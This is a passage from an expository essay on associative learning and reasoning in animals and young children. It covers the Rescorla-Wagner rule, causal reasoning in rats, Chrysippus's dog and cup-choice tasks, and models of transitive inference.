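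Because the learning rate stays the same, recent trials count for more than old ones. If the food stops, the strength falls by a fifth on every trial, while an urn with a thousand extra red balls would need a thousand blue ones to get back to 0.5. The disadvantage is that the strength never settles. If food follows a random 75 per cent of tones, the strength averages 0.75 but keeps varying with a standard deviation of about 0.14, as calculated from a formula that Yuille (2005) derived in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*. A learning rate that shrinks over time, as the urn's does, removes this variation.

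Engineers know the Rescorla-Wagner rule as the delta rule and use it to train the perceptron, a simple neural network. Dawson argues in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning* that the Rescorla-Wagner model and the perceptron are formally equivalent but can still make different predictions about conditioning experiments because their algorithms differ.

### Blocking and contingency

In the late 1960s Leon Kamin gave rats a shock after a noise until they feared the noise. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. When he tested the light alone, the rats showed little fear, although a shock had followed it every time. Rats that had received only the combined trials did fear the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

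One could say the rats reason that the noise already accounts for the shock, so there is no reason to think the light matters. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gets the same result by addition, because its expectation is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. If the noise already has a strength of 1, the shock produces no error and the light gains nothing. If both cues start at 0, each gains 0.2 on the first combined trial and 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 on the second, and both end up close to 0.5.

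Adding strengths together also makes the rule sensitive to how much difference a cue makes. Suppose food arrives on 80 per cent of trials with a tone and 30 per cent of trials without one. The chamber itself acts as a cue that is always present. On trials without the tone, only the chamber's strength contributes to the expectation, so it moves towards 0.3. On trials with the tone, the two strengths together move towards 0.8, which leaves 0.5 for the tone. In general, the cue's strength settles at

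Δ*P* = *P*(food | tone) − *P*(food | no tone)

where the vertical line means "given". Gershman (2025), in *Bridging Computation and Representation in Associative Learning*, points out that this difference has a causal meaning. If the tone never prevents food and nothing hidden causes both, Δ*P* is the probability that the tone is both necessary and sufficient for food.

The result holds only if the probabilities stay constant and trials with and without the tone both keep occurring. The learning rate must also be the same whether or not food arrives, although Rescorla and Wagner allowed it to differ. Even then, only the average strength settles at Δ*P*.

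With several cues, the rule also requires their effects to be additive. Suppose two causes each independently produce an outcome half the time. Together they produce it 75 per cent of the time, rather than the 100 per cent that adding their effects would give. If each cause alone and the two together occur equally often, the rule gives each cause a strength of about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Yuille shows that a variant which changes a cue's strength only when no other cue is present would recover 0.5. But that variant can't learn about a tone played in a chamber that is always present, because the chamber is also a cue.

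The rule also needs a link from strengths to behaviour, and the obvious ones fail. If an animal responds according to its total expectation, extra food between tones should make no difference, because food still arrives on 80 per cent of trials with the tone. But the extra food makes animals respond less to the tone. If the animal instead responds to the tone's own strength, the place of testing shouldn't matter, but it did in an experiment by Rescorla. He gave animals food equally often with and without a cue, which should leave the cue with no strength. They responded to the cue about as much as to the chamber alone, but in a new place they responded more to the cue than to the place alone.

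Gershman keeps a learning rule close to Rescorla and Wagner's but changes the response rule so that the animal compares the rate of food during the cue with the background rate. He also replaces separate trials with continuous time. One reason is that if an experimenter lengthens the cue and the gaps between cues in the same proportion, animals still need about the same number of pairings to learn, which the original model doesn't predict.

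### Revising an earlier lesson

Backward blocking reverses the order of Kamin's two stages. A man has an allergic reaction after eating prawns and peanuts together, and later has the same reaction after eating prawns alone. Many people who hear this become less suspicious of the peanuts, although he hasn't eaten any since. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this drop in suspicion, because it changes only the strengths of cues that are present. Both foods reach a strength of 0.5 in the first stage. In the second, the prawns rise to 1 but the peanuts stay at 0.5.

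In 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman amended the rule by giving a negative learning rate to a cue that is expected but absent. If the rate is 0.2 for the prawns and −0.1 for the absent peanuts, the first meal of prawns alone raises the prawns to 0.6 and lowers the peanuts to 0.45. After many such meals the prawns approach 1 and the peanuts approach 0.25. The amendment requires the learner to have some representation of the missing cue. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, regard this requirement as fairly uncontroversial, because other experiments have shown that animals can learn about things that are not physically there.

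Comparator models explain the effect without any change in what the learner stored about the peanuts. In these models, the response to a cue depends on how well it predicts the outcome compared with the cues that accompanied it, so strengthening the link between the prawns and the outcome weakens the response to the peanuts. Animals show a similar effect with their surroundings. Gershman cites experiments in which, after conditioning, time in the chamber without food increased the response to a cue, while extra food there reduced it.

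Backward blocking is harder to find in rats. Ralph Miller and Helena Matute obtained it in 1996 by using a neutral outcome during training and only afterwards pairing that outcome with something important. A simple rule can therefore imitate reassessing old evidence, but only with a memory of absent cues or a comparison at the time of the response, neither of which the original model had.

### Rats that sound their own tone

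A woman who hears her doorbell expects a visitor, unless she has just pressed the bell herself. Her association between the chime and visitors is the same in both cases, but in the second she knows what caused the chime.

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) ran a similar test on rats (*Causal Reasoning in Rats*). Each day for six days, every rat had four trials in which a ten-second light came before a tone, four in which the light came before ten seconds of sugar solution, and four in which a noise and the sugar came together. (Some rats heard clicks instead of the light, and for some the tone and the noise were swapped.) The researchers expected the rats to treat the light as a common cause of the tone and the sugar.

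The researchers then put a lever in the chamber for the first time. For some rats, each press sounded the tone, and each of these rats had a partner in the next chamber that heard the same tones whatever it did. The researchers counted how often the rats poked their noses into the feeder during the tone, as a measure of how strongly they expected sugar. Rats that sounded the tone themselves poked less than rats that only heard it. The noise, which had come with the sugar directly, produced no such difference.

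A causal Bayes net, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached, predicts this result. When an outside action produces an effect, one deletes the arrow from the usual cause, because the effect is no longer evidence for that cause. A tone produced by the lever therefore gives no reason to expect the light, and so none to expect sugar. By contrast, a chain of associations from tone to light to sugar works the same way whatever produces the tone. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that current associative theories could not explain the rats' behaviour.

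The experiment's design is stronger than its results. Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006) started with 32 rats but analysed only 23, according to *Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats*. They excluded five for failing to learn and lost the data from four through equipment failure. The crucial comparison, between the lever's effect on the tone and its effect on the noise, only just reached the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.05).

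A second experiment used 40 rats and compared common-cause training with a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the sugar. In a chain, producing the tone should be as good a sign of sugar as hearing it. Only the common-cause rats clearly poked less when they had sounded the tone themselves. The two kinds of training did not differ significantly in this reduction during the tone, but they did between 10 and 20 seconds after it ended, when the common-cause rats had no particular reason to expect sugar.

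Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a simpler explanation called response competition, in which a rat busy with the lever has less time for the feeder. The original team had considered and rejected this explanation, partly because rats that produced the tone pressed the lever about as often as rats that merely heard it (21 times against 19, on average). But those totals don't show what the rats were doing during the tone, and a programming error had lost the lever data from the second experiment. Dwyer and colleagues repeated both experiments and recorded the presses during the tone. Rats approached the feeder less in the conditions where they pressed the lever more. This reduction also appeared in the control conditions, where the causal account predicts none.

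The original group did find the same pattern in later experiments, including some that Leising, Wong and colleagues published in 2008. Dwyer and Burgess accept that the response-competition explanation doesn't prove rats cannot reason about causes. They prefer this explanation because of Morgan's Canon, the principle that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can explain its behaviour.

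It isn't always obvious which explanation is simpler. Munir Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk reproduced the rat results with an associative model in which pressing the lever comes to inhibit the expectation of food. Dwyer and Burgess note that the model combines so many mechanisms that one can work out its predictions only through extensive simulation. They ask whether a large number of low-level processes is really simpler than a few higher ones.

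Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, measured the behaviour more finely. They gave 20 rats common-cause training and recorded nosing of the feeder, contact with the lever and movement around the chamber every tenth of a second. As before, rats that had produced the tone spent less time at the feeder during it than their partners did. But in the ten seconds before the tone, they had spent more time there than their partners, and the difference was nearly as large.

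Neither earlier explanation predicts this rise. Bowers and Timberlake suggest that a hungry rat searches for food in a fixed sequence, first nosing around where food has appeared and then grabbing small objects as it would grab prey. When a rat presses the lever, it has therefore just left the feeder. The partners' visits to the feeder also rose before they touched the lever and dropped afterward, even though their touches produced no tone.

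Other measurements count against the two earlier accounts. If the rats that produced the tone expected less food, their other feeding behaviour should have declined too, but they moved around at least as much as their partners. If the lever was keeping them from a feeder a few centimetres away, it would probably also have kept them from the far end of the chamber, but they spent at least as much time there as their partners. The sequence model fitted the data far better than its rivals, with a squared error of 2.35 against 37 to 50. It had five adjustable numbers and the rivals had one to three, but it still came out ahead on a measure that penalises extra ones. The experiment had no chain or direct-cause condition, so it can't settle whether the effect depends on causal structure.

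People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same data because they mean different things by "causal". In a 2013 experiment, thirsty rats learned that pressing a lever brought water, and then that it also produced a tone. Experimenters then removed the lever and followed the tone with a shock. When the lever returned, these rats pressed it less than rats that had never had the tone paired with shock. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, calls this "perhaps the best direct evidence for causal induction" in an animal, because a tone that merely predicted the shock would be no reason to avoid the lever. The original report, *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, argues that this kind of causal reasoning can rest on associations. A chain of associations from lever to tone to shock would be enough to make a rat press less.

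### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that induction happens. He held that people and animals form expectations by making a guess, or conjecture, and keeping it until something refutes it, rather than by extracting them from repeated observations. He used to tell students to observe carefully and write down what they observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe. The porter has the same problem, since he has to decide in advance that lateness matters and the colour of the engine doesn't.

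Popper was right that the observations alone don't justify the urn's prediction, because the same record of ten trains leads to different predictions under different assumptions. Another porter might add a blue ball for every late train and a red one for every punctual train. After eight late trains out of ten, his urn would give a probability of only 3/12 that the next train will be late. Someone who assumed at the start that every sequence of late and punctual trains was equally likely would still say 0.5.

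In 1983 Popper and David Miller went further and argued that evidence never gives inductive support, not even probabilistic support. Suppose someone rolls a die and reports that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the hypothesis "six" into two statements that together are equivalent to it, "six or even" and "six or odd". The evidence already implies "six or even", so they took "six or odd" to be the part that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Richard Jeffrey and other critics replied that "six or odd" is not the part that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability had to fall because it covers rolls of 1, 3 and 5, which the evidence rules out.

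Defenders of simple inductors reply more directly with the example of a program, which someone could have written in the 1960s, that counts pairs of letters and predicts that common pairs will recur. After processing enough English text, it predicts a *u* after a *q*. Anyone can inspect its code and see that it never forms the conjecture that patterns repeat, because it is built to predict repetition from the start. A program that did what Popper described would need one part to generate hypotheses, another to test them and a third to discard the failures. The letter counter has no such parts, but an observer can recognise it as inductive from its predictions.

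A Popperian can answer that the expectation of repetition is itself a conjecture that the programmer built in. Popper held that animals are born with expectations, so he could say the same of a rat. The remaining disagreement is mostly about definitions. Both sides agree on what the program does at every step, but they differ over whether an expectation that nobody formulated counts as a conjecture, and whether prediction without explanation counts as knowledge.

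Whether a system generates and rejects hypotheses depends on its mechanism. The urn does neither, and it would keep predicting in the same way even after a century of trains that strictly alternated between late and punctual. A system that held the hypothesis "every train is late" would drop it at the first punctual train, while a Rescorla-Wagner strength would fall by only a fifth.

Psychologists have looked for such jumps in animals, and Blaisdell traces the idea that animals test hypotheses to Krechevsky's work in 1932. In 2004 Randy Gallistel and two colleagues showed that the smooth learning curves in textbooks often come from averaging many animals, each of which improves abruptly at a different time. However, an abrupt change does not prove that the animal was testing a hypothesis, because an association that strengthens gradually will also produce a sudden change in behaviour if the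 animal responds only once the strength passes a threshold.

Noticing a pattern does not prove logical inference either. The porter could keep two urns, one for trains that follow a late train and one for trains that follow a punctual one, each starting with one red ball for late and one blue ball for on time. After twenty trains that are alternately late and on time, starting with a late one, the urn for trains after a punctual one holds ten red balls and one blue. It gives a probability of 10/11 that the next train will be late, which fits the pattern, although the porter has only added balls to the urns.

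## Choosing by exclusion, from Chrysippus's dog to food under cups

A dog chasing its quarry reaches a place where three paths meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without stopping to sniff. The story goes back to Chrysippus, a Greek logician of the third century BC, whose own version has not survived. Aberdein, in *Logic for Dogs*, takes it from Sextus Empiricus, who wrote about four centuries later. According to Sextus, Chrysippus held that the dog "in effect reasons" like this:

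- The animal went this way, that way or the other way.
- It did not go this way, and it did not go that way.
- Therefore it went the other way.

Logicians call this inference the disjunctive syllogism. Its simplest form is "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". With three paths, the dog has to apply it twice, ruling out one path each time. On the symbolic account, something in the dog stands for "or", something stands for "not", and the same step would work whatever P and Q were about.

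In 1615 scholars at Cambridge debated before King James whether dogs could make syllogisms. Matthew Wren argued that the dog smelt its quarry on the third path, and the poet Coleridge later supposed that a breeze had carried the scent. Scent may explain the story, but we still wouldn't know what a dog would do if no scent reached it. Philo of Alexandria had accepted that the dog smelt nothing and thought instinct took it down the remaining path. Chrysippus may have thought so too, since "in effect" can mean that the dog only behaves as a reasoner would.

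### Probabilities on a map

In *Chrysippus' dog as a case study in non-linguistic cognition*, the philosopher Michael Rescorla (2009; not the Rescorla of the Rescorla-Wagner rule) argued that probabilistic reasoning over a mental map would explain the dog's behaviour equally well. He based this explanation on robotics, where a robot can find its way with a map that gives each place a probability and revises these probabilities with each sensor reading.

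Suppose the dog gives each path an initial probability of one third. If its nose never fails, finding no scent on the first path lowers that path's probability to 0 and raises the others to one half each. Finding none on the second raises the third to 1, so the dog reaches the same conclusion as the syllogism.

Now suppose the dog misses one scent in ten but never smells one that isn't there. After each sniff without a scent, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of that path by 0.1, then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1.

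| | First path | Second path | Third path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sniffing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| No scent on the first | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| No scent on the second | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

In general, if the dog misses a scent with probability *m*, the third path ends up with a probability of 1 / (1 + 2*m*). The calculation also explains why the dog doesn't sniff a third time. Another sniff couldn't improve its choice, because even if the dog found no scent, all three paths would be back at one third and it would have no reason to prefer another path.

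This account needs no symbols for "or" and "not", but the dog still has to treat the paths as alternatives, so that evidence against one raises the probability of the others. The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 serves the same function as "or" in the syllogism. The dog also needs a complete list of places the hare could have gone. If it allows a 10 per cent chance that the hare doubled back, and 30 per cent for each of the three paths, ruling out two paths by an error-free sense of smell raises the probability of the third only to 75 per cent.

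Whether such updating counts as inference depends on how broadly one uses the word. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, describes inference as a way people and animals try to represent the world accurately and coherently. Updating a map fits that description, and Rescorla calls it reasoning, though not deduction.

A simple device can do the updating, however. Three identical upright tanks are connected at the bottom and filled with water, and each tank's share of the water represents the probability of one path. When the dog finds no scent on the first path, the first tank is narrowed to a tenth of its cross-sectional area. Water flows into the other two until the levels match, and the shares become 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48. If the second tank is also narrowed to a tenth, the third holds 0.83 of the water. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla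 discusses models in which mental processes "conform, or approximately conform" to the norms of probability. The tanks also conform to these norms, without operating on any expression.

### Two cups

Psychologists use cups instead of paths. In a task that Josep Call introduced in 2004, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows that one cup is empty and lets the animal choose. Apes, monkeys, dogs, ravens and parrots have passed, although in many species only some individuals do. In *The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood*, Mody and Carey (2016) gave 24 toddlers aged 23 months a version with buckets and a ball. The toddlers went to the correct bucket on 78.5 per cent of trials.

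A toddler who learns that one bucket is empty could find the ball by concluding that it must be in the other. She could also think of each bucket separately as a place where the ball might be. She would then rule out the empty one and search the other because the ball might be there, without being any more confident of this than she was at the start. Or she might have no idea where the ball is and just avoid the bucket she knows is empty. All of these would lead her to the same bucket, as would a map with probabilities.

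Some animals can avoid an empty cup without having seen that it is empty. In an older task, the experimenter puts a different food in each of two cups, removes one food out of the animal's sight, and then shows the animal which food it was. Some apes and grey parrots then pick the cup with the remaining food, so they must have worked out which cup was empty. They could have done this without becoming any surer that the other cup held food.

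A better test is whether ruling out one place makes an animal more confident about another. In an experiment published in 2001, Watson and colleagues had a person carry a toy behind three screens in turn and come out without it. Children aged four to six moved faster from the second screen to the third than from the first to the second, as if they knew the toy had to be behind the third, but dogs slowed down. If a dog's speed reflects its confidence, the slowing counts against both Rescorla's map and the syllogism, because on both accounts the third screen becomes more likely after each failure. Mody and Carey note that one would expect slowing from extinction, the weakening of a response that brings no reward.

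Call and Malinda Carpenter let chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children look into three tubes before choosing one. After seeing that two were empty, the chimpanzees chose the third without looking into it in only 14 per cent of trials, and the children in 5 per cent. Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?*, point out that both groups chose without a further look almost as often after seeing only one empty tube. An animal that was fairly sure of the third tube might still check it, so these results are weaker evidence than a choice between cups.

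### Four cups

Mody and Carey designed such a choice. An experimenter sets out two pairs of cups, A with B and C with D. She hides one sticker in each pair, behind a screen so that the child can't see which cup receives it. Then the child learns that A is empty. B must therefore contain a sticker, while C and D each have a one-in-two chance of containing one.

The accounts now make different predictions, at least for a child who never loses track:

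| How the child chooses | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive syllogism | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilities, always taking the likeliest cup | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilities, choosing cups in proportion to them | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One guess for each pair, treated as fact | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Each cup separately possible | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Avoiding the empty cup | 33% | 33% | 33% |

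The row about guesses comes from a proposal by Brian Leahy and Susan Carey that young children and animals imagine one location for each sticker and forget that they were guessing. If a child guessed A and it turns out to be empty, she changes her guess to B, but she is then as sure of her guess about the other pair as she is of B.

Mody and Carey tested 96 children, 24 in each of four age groups. Each child competed with a second experimenter, and a trial ended as soon as one of them found a sticker, so the first choice mattered. The children first practised with three cups, with one sticker hidden in a single cup and another in one of a pair. In each of the four test trials that followed, the second experimenter opened an empty cup before the child chose.

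| Age | Certain cup in practice | Certain cup in test |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they spread their choices evenly over the other three. The older groups all chose B more often than the 33 per cent expected by chance. But a child who makes one guess for each pair would also exceed that figure, choosing B half the time. Judging from the statistics Mody and Carey report, the five-year-olds' 76 per cent is clearly above 50, but the three-year-olds' 58 per cent is not.

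The youngest children may have failed because four cups and two stickers were too much to remember. They may instead have lacked the concept "or", since children don't usually say the word until about age three.

### Baboons and a parrot

An animal that passed without knowing the word would show that the task doesn't require it. *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (Ferrigno and colleagues, 2021) claimed that monkeys can pass. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) reports that four of that study's nine zoo-housed olive baboons passed the preliminary tests. Each baboon chose one of the four cups and then one of the remaining three. If the first cup was empty, it should try the other cup in that pair, and if it found food, it should move to the other pair.

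As a group, the four baboons chose correctly more often than chance after finding an empty cup. Three did so individually, and two of them also beat the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But after finding food, those three moved to the other pair no more often than chance. Jones and Call warn that letting animals make the first choice may help them after an empty cup. In a row of evenly spaced cups, an animal that always tries a neighbouring cup next will stay in the same pair 75 per cent of the time. This habit should also have kept the baboons in the same pair after finding food, though, so it can't be the whole explanation.

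Pepperberg and colleagues tested one grey parrot, Griffin, who was about 20 years old. He could name objects and colours in English but knew no words for "or" or "not". He chose the certain cup on 15 of 16 trials, then on 13 and 15 of 16 in two later series, which is about 90 per cent overall and more than the five-year-olds managed. A colour preference and an injured foot had spoiled his choices in some 60 earlier trials over two years, but he might have learnt from those trials to pick the cup beside the empty one.

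To check this, the researchers mixed in eight trials with a nut in only one pair, and showed him an empty cup from the other pair. He never picked the cup beside it. He chose from the pair with the nut on six trials and picked the empty cup itself on two. In the next series they hid a nut in one pair and a Skittle, which he liked better, in the other. After seeing an empty cup in the nut's pair, he could take a certain nut or gamble on the Skittle. He gambled on five of eight trials, although the researchers had rigged two of those so that he would win. On ordinary trials he kept choosing the cup beside the empty one.

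These controls are good evidence against the learnt rule. They don't favour deduction over probabilities, because a bird could also use probabilities to weigh a certain nut against a one-in-two chance of a Skittle. A bird that multiplies value by probability will gamble if it likes a Skittle more than twice as much as a nut. Pepperberg and colleagues accept that Griffin may have pictured each pair, crossing out the empty cup and raising his expectation for its neighbour, without a symbol for "not". They also note that his working memory for hidden objects is about as good as an adult human's, which may partly explain why he did better than children.

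### Could probabilities explain success?

Rescorla's account predicts success in the four-cup task. Seeing that A is empty moves A's probability to B and leaves C and D unchanged, provided the map keeps the pairs separate. Mody and Carey concede that they can't tell whether a child was certain about B or just more confident in it than in the others. But they take it as a sign of deduction that the older children chose the certain cup as often in the test as in practice, where they saw a sticker go into a single cup. A map predicts the same result, because it gives the certain cup a probability of 1 in both cases.

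Other evidence counts against a map of places. In her doctoral research, Mody showed children that a pair of blocks set off a machine, that a second pair did too, and that one block from the first pair did nothing alone. When she asked them to set off the machine, the two-and-a-half-year-olds chose at random among the other three blocks, while children aged three to five picked the first pair's other block more often than chance. A child who succeeds with both cups and blocks is using something more general than a map of hiding places, which could be a rule of logic or a habit of shifting probability among any set of alternatives.

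A variant of the task tests the opposite inference. In a 2021 study by Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw, a sock puppet chose first and found a sticker half the time. When it did, the child should have switched to the other pair, but according to Jones and Call, children don't do this reliably until they are five. On a map, finding the sticker in A reduces the probability of B to 0 by the same rule that raises it to 1 when A is empty, so one would expect children to master both inferences together. A logical explanation for the gap could be that younger children understand "A or B" as allowing both. But they may also simply be drawn back to the place where the puppet has just found a sticker.

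Chimpanzees show the reverse pattern. In a 2023 study by Engelmann and colleagues, they stayed with the correct pair on 48 per cent of trials after seeing an empty cup, but moved to the other pair on 85 per cent after seeing food removed. Chance would give 33 and 67 per cent. Engelmann and colleagues suggested that a chimpanzee marks one broad location for each piece of food. Seeing an empty cup shrinks that location, and seeing the food removed deletes it. If the animal then chooses at random between the remaining locations, it should score 50 and 100 per cent, not far from the actual results. Such an animal would choose from a map without using the probabilities on it.

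Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, went back to two cups but revealed the evidence only after the chimpanzee had chosen. One cup hid a grape. Once the chimpanzee had picked a cup, the experimenter left it closed, showed what was in the other cup and removed that cup. The chimpanzee could then keep its cup or exchange it for half a grape. In the first version, whether the other cup had held the grape made no significant difference overall to how often the chimpanzees exchanged. The researchers then moved the half grape away from where the removed cup had stood, and mimed taking out a grape when that cup was empty. The nine chimpanzees now accepted the half grape on about 71 per cent of trials if the other cup had held the grape, and on about 13 per cent if it had been empty (averaging their individual rates).

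The contents of one cup therefore changed how they treated another cup they had not seen inside. An animal that considered each cup separately would have no reason to do this. But Jones and Call say that neither this test nor the four-cup task can show whether an animal is making a deduction or adjusting a probability and choosing accordingly.

In a 2025 study, 19 great apes did both versions of the four-cup task. When the experimenter removed the first cup, the apes changed pairs on 60 per cent of trials if it was empty and 69 per cent if it held food, a small difference in the right direction. When the apes made the first choice themselves, one five-year-old orangutan did much better, changing pairs on 8 per cent of trials after an empty cup and 89 per cent after finding food.

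She could have done this by following the rule "move after a win, stay after a loss". Jones and Call therefore added trials with both pieces of food in the same pair, where the rule gives the wrong answer. The orangutan made some of the errors this rule would produce. As a group, the apes changed their choices according to where the food had gone, but they no longer succeeded on the ordinary trials mixed in with the new ones. Jones and Call concluded that the four-cup task is beyond great apes, though they acknowledged that the changing procedure may have overloaded the animals.

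Researchers have also tested whether apes can prepare for two outcomes at once. When a ball could fall from either end of a forked tube, apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children usually put a hand under only one end. In a later experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, a stone falling from a tube could remove either of two rewards. Chimpanzees acted to protect both rewards more often when the tube had an exit above each. Redshaw and Suddendorf objected in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* that an ape might do the same if it simply wanted both rewards and noticed both exits. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) replied in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* that no single task is a straightforward test.

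Pepperberg and colleagues proposed testing for "not" and "or" with tasks in which ruling out a hiding place does not help. For example, Griffin might learn that one object means a reward will appear on the left, and that anything else means it will appear on the right. In similar experiments, human infants have learnt the rule for the object but not the rule for everything else.

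## Ordering items by stored rank or by step-by-step deduction

If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this a transitive inference. On the symbolic account, the reasoner applies a rule with three variables: if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. The same rule works for "heavier" and "earlier", but not for "is the mother of".

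Jean Piaget believed that children can't make such inferences until they are about seven. In 1971 Peter Bryant and Thomas Trabasso proposed that younger children might fail only because they forget the premises. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains another problem with three-item tests. Alice is always the tall one and Carol never is, so a child can ignore Betty and still answer correctly. Bryant and Trabasso therefore used five rods, A to E, and trained children thoroughly on the four neighbouring pairs, AB, BC, CD and DE. The important test is B against D, because the children have never compared these two and each has been the longer rod in one pair and the shorter in another.

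Animals can do the task with pictures. An experimenter fixes a hidden order, shows the animal two pictures that are next to each other in that order, and rewards it for choosing the earlier one. In 1977 Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers reported that squirrel monkeys trained this way did about as well on new pairs as four-year-old children. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports that at least 20 species have since shown some form of the ability.

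### One number per item

A learner can pass the test by storing one number for each item, its rank, and choosing the item with the higher rank. Suppose training makes each item's rank exactly 1 higher than the next one's. If A has rank *r*, the others have *r* − 1, *r* − 2, *r* − 3 and *r* − 4, and the sum of their squares is

5*r*<sup>2</sup> − 20*r* + 30

This sum is smallest when *r* = 2, so the smallest set of ranks that fits the training is 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. B therefore ranks above D by 1 − (−1) = 2. The learner has never compared B with D and does not represent a rule of transitivity. It gets the right answer because the order of numbers is transitive, much as the ruler box adds correctly because lengths add.

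A variant of the Rescorla-Wagner rule reaches these ranks if it corrects the difference between the two items rather than the value of each one. Suppose all ranks start at 0, the target difference is 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. On the first AB trial the error is 1, so A rises to 0.2 and B falls to −0.2. On the first BC trial the difference is −0.2 and the error is 1.2, so B rises to 0.04 and C falls to −0.24. After one trial each of CD and DE, the five ranks are 0.2, 0.04, 0.008, 0.0016 and −0.2496, which is already the right order. Each correction adds to one item what it subtracts from the other, so the ranks always sum to zero. With more training they settle at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

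Stored ranks also explain the symbolic distance effect, the finding that people and animals usually compare two items more accurately the further apart they are in the order. If random noise enters each comparison, it will reverse a rank difference of 1 more often than a difference of 3. Someone who worked through the premises one at a time would presumably have more trouble with distant items, because more premises separate them.

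### Rewards, leaks and positions

Many psychologists have looked for an explanation in rewards alone, but a record of how often each picture has been rewarded is not enough. B is rewarded whenever it appears with C and never when it appears with A. C and D are also rewarded in one pairing and not the other, so a learner that stores only these frequencies will value all three pictures at about one half. It will choose correctly between A and E but guess between B and D.

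Value transfer theory solves this problem by letting value pass between pictures that appear together. Suppose A starts with a value of 1, while B, C and D start with 0.5 each and E starts with 0. If each picture also receives a tenth of the total value of the picture ranked just above it, the totals are 1 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.56 for C, 0.556 for D and about 0.056 for E. B's total is now higher than D's, but only by 0.044.

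*Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) proposes a model called betasort that stores positions instead of rewards. The model represents each picture's place on a line from 0 to 1 with a beta distribution, a spread of likely positions set by two parameters. *U* counts evidence that the picture belongs near the top, and *L* counts evidence that it belongs near the bottom. The best estimate of the picture's position is *U* / (*U* + *L*), and the spread narrows as the counts grow. To choose between two pictures, the model draws a random position from each one's distribution and picks the picture with the higher position.

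After a correct choice, the model makes every estimate more certain without moving it. Errors do move estimates, so if the model wrongly picks E over C, it lowers E and raises C. It also raises A and B, lowers F and G, and leaves D where it is, although none of those five was on the screen. The amended Rescorla-Wagner rule for backward blocking likewise had to change the strength of an absent cue. Before each update, the model shrinks all the old counts a little so that recent trials matter more.

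Jensen and colleagues fitted betasort and two rival models to the choices of three rhesus macaques, which learnt a new list of seven pictures in every session. After training on neighbouring pairs, the monkeys were close to chance on the middle pairs they had practised, but did better on middle pairs they had never seen, and better still when the two pictures were further apart. Betasort reproduced this distance effect, while Q-learning, a standard reward learner, stayed at exactly 50 per cent on all the middle pairs. Betasort's predictions differed significantly from the monkeys' choices on 5 of the 21 possible pairs, against 9 for Q-learning. A version of betasort that updated only the visible pictures differed on 6, but did clearly worse on the untrained middle pairs. With 19 students, betasort again came closest, but it differed on 9 pairs, mainly because the students learnt the neighbouring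 pairs much faster, probably by memorising some of them.

### Extra practice on one pair

Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman saw that ordinary training, which presents every pair equally often, could hide a weakness in reward-based models. They trained pigeons on a five-item list and then presented only DE for hundreds of trials. Choosing D was rewarded, so in a reward-based model its value should climb towards the maximum and the pigeons should come to prefer D to B. Given B and D, the pigeons still chose B, while the associative models the researchers simulated either dropped to chance or chose D.

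Jensen and colleagues put the extra practice first in their 2017 experiment. Three macaques saw only the pair FG for 40 trials, before seeing any other picture from the list of seven. They then had 300 trials with the neighbouring pairs and every pair that included F or G, and finally 420 trials with all 21 pairs. Another 33 students did the same with half as many trials. If reward history determines choice, both groups should have favoured F over new pictures.

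The monkeys instead chose F less than half the time on the first trial that set it against a new picture, although choosing it had always earned a reward. Each monkey had completed between 20 and 76 sessions with this design, always with new pictures, and Jensen and colleagues think the monkeys had learnt that the pictures shown first belong near the bottom. Their accuracy on FG also dropped from about 90 to 70 per cent as soon as other pairs appeared. The students, who were new to the task, chose F about 80 per cent of the time when it first appeared with a new picture, but had reversed this preference by the fourth such trial.

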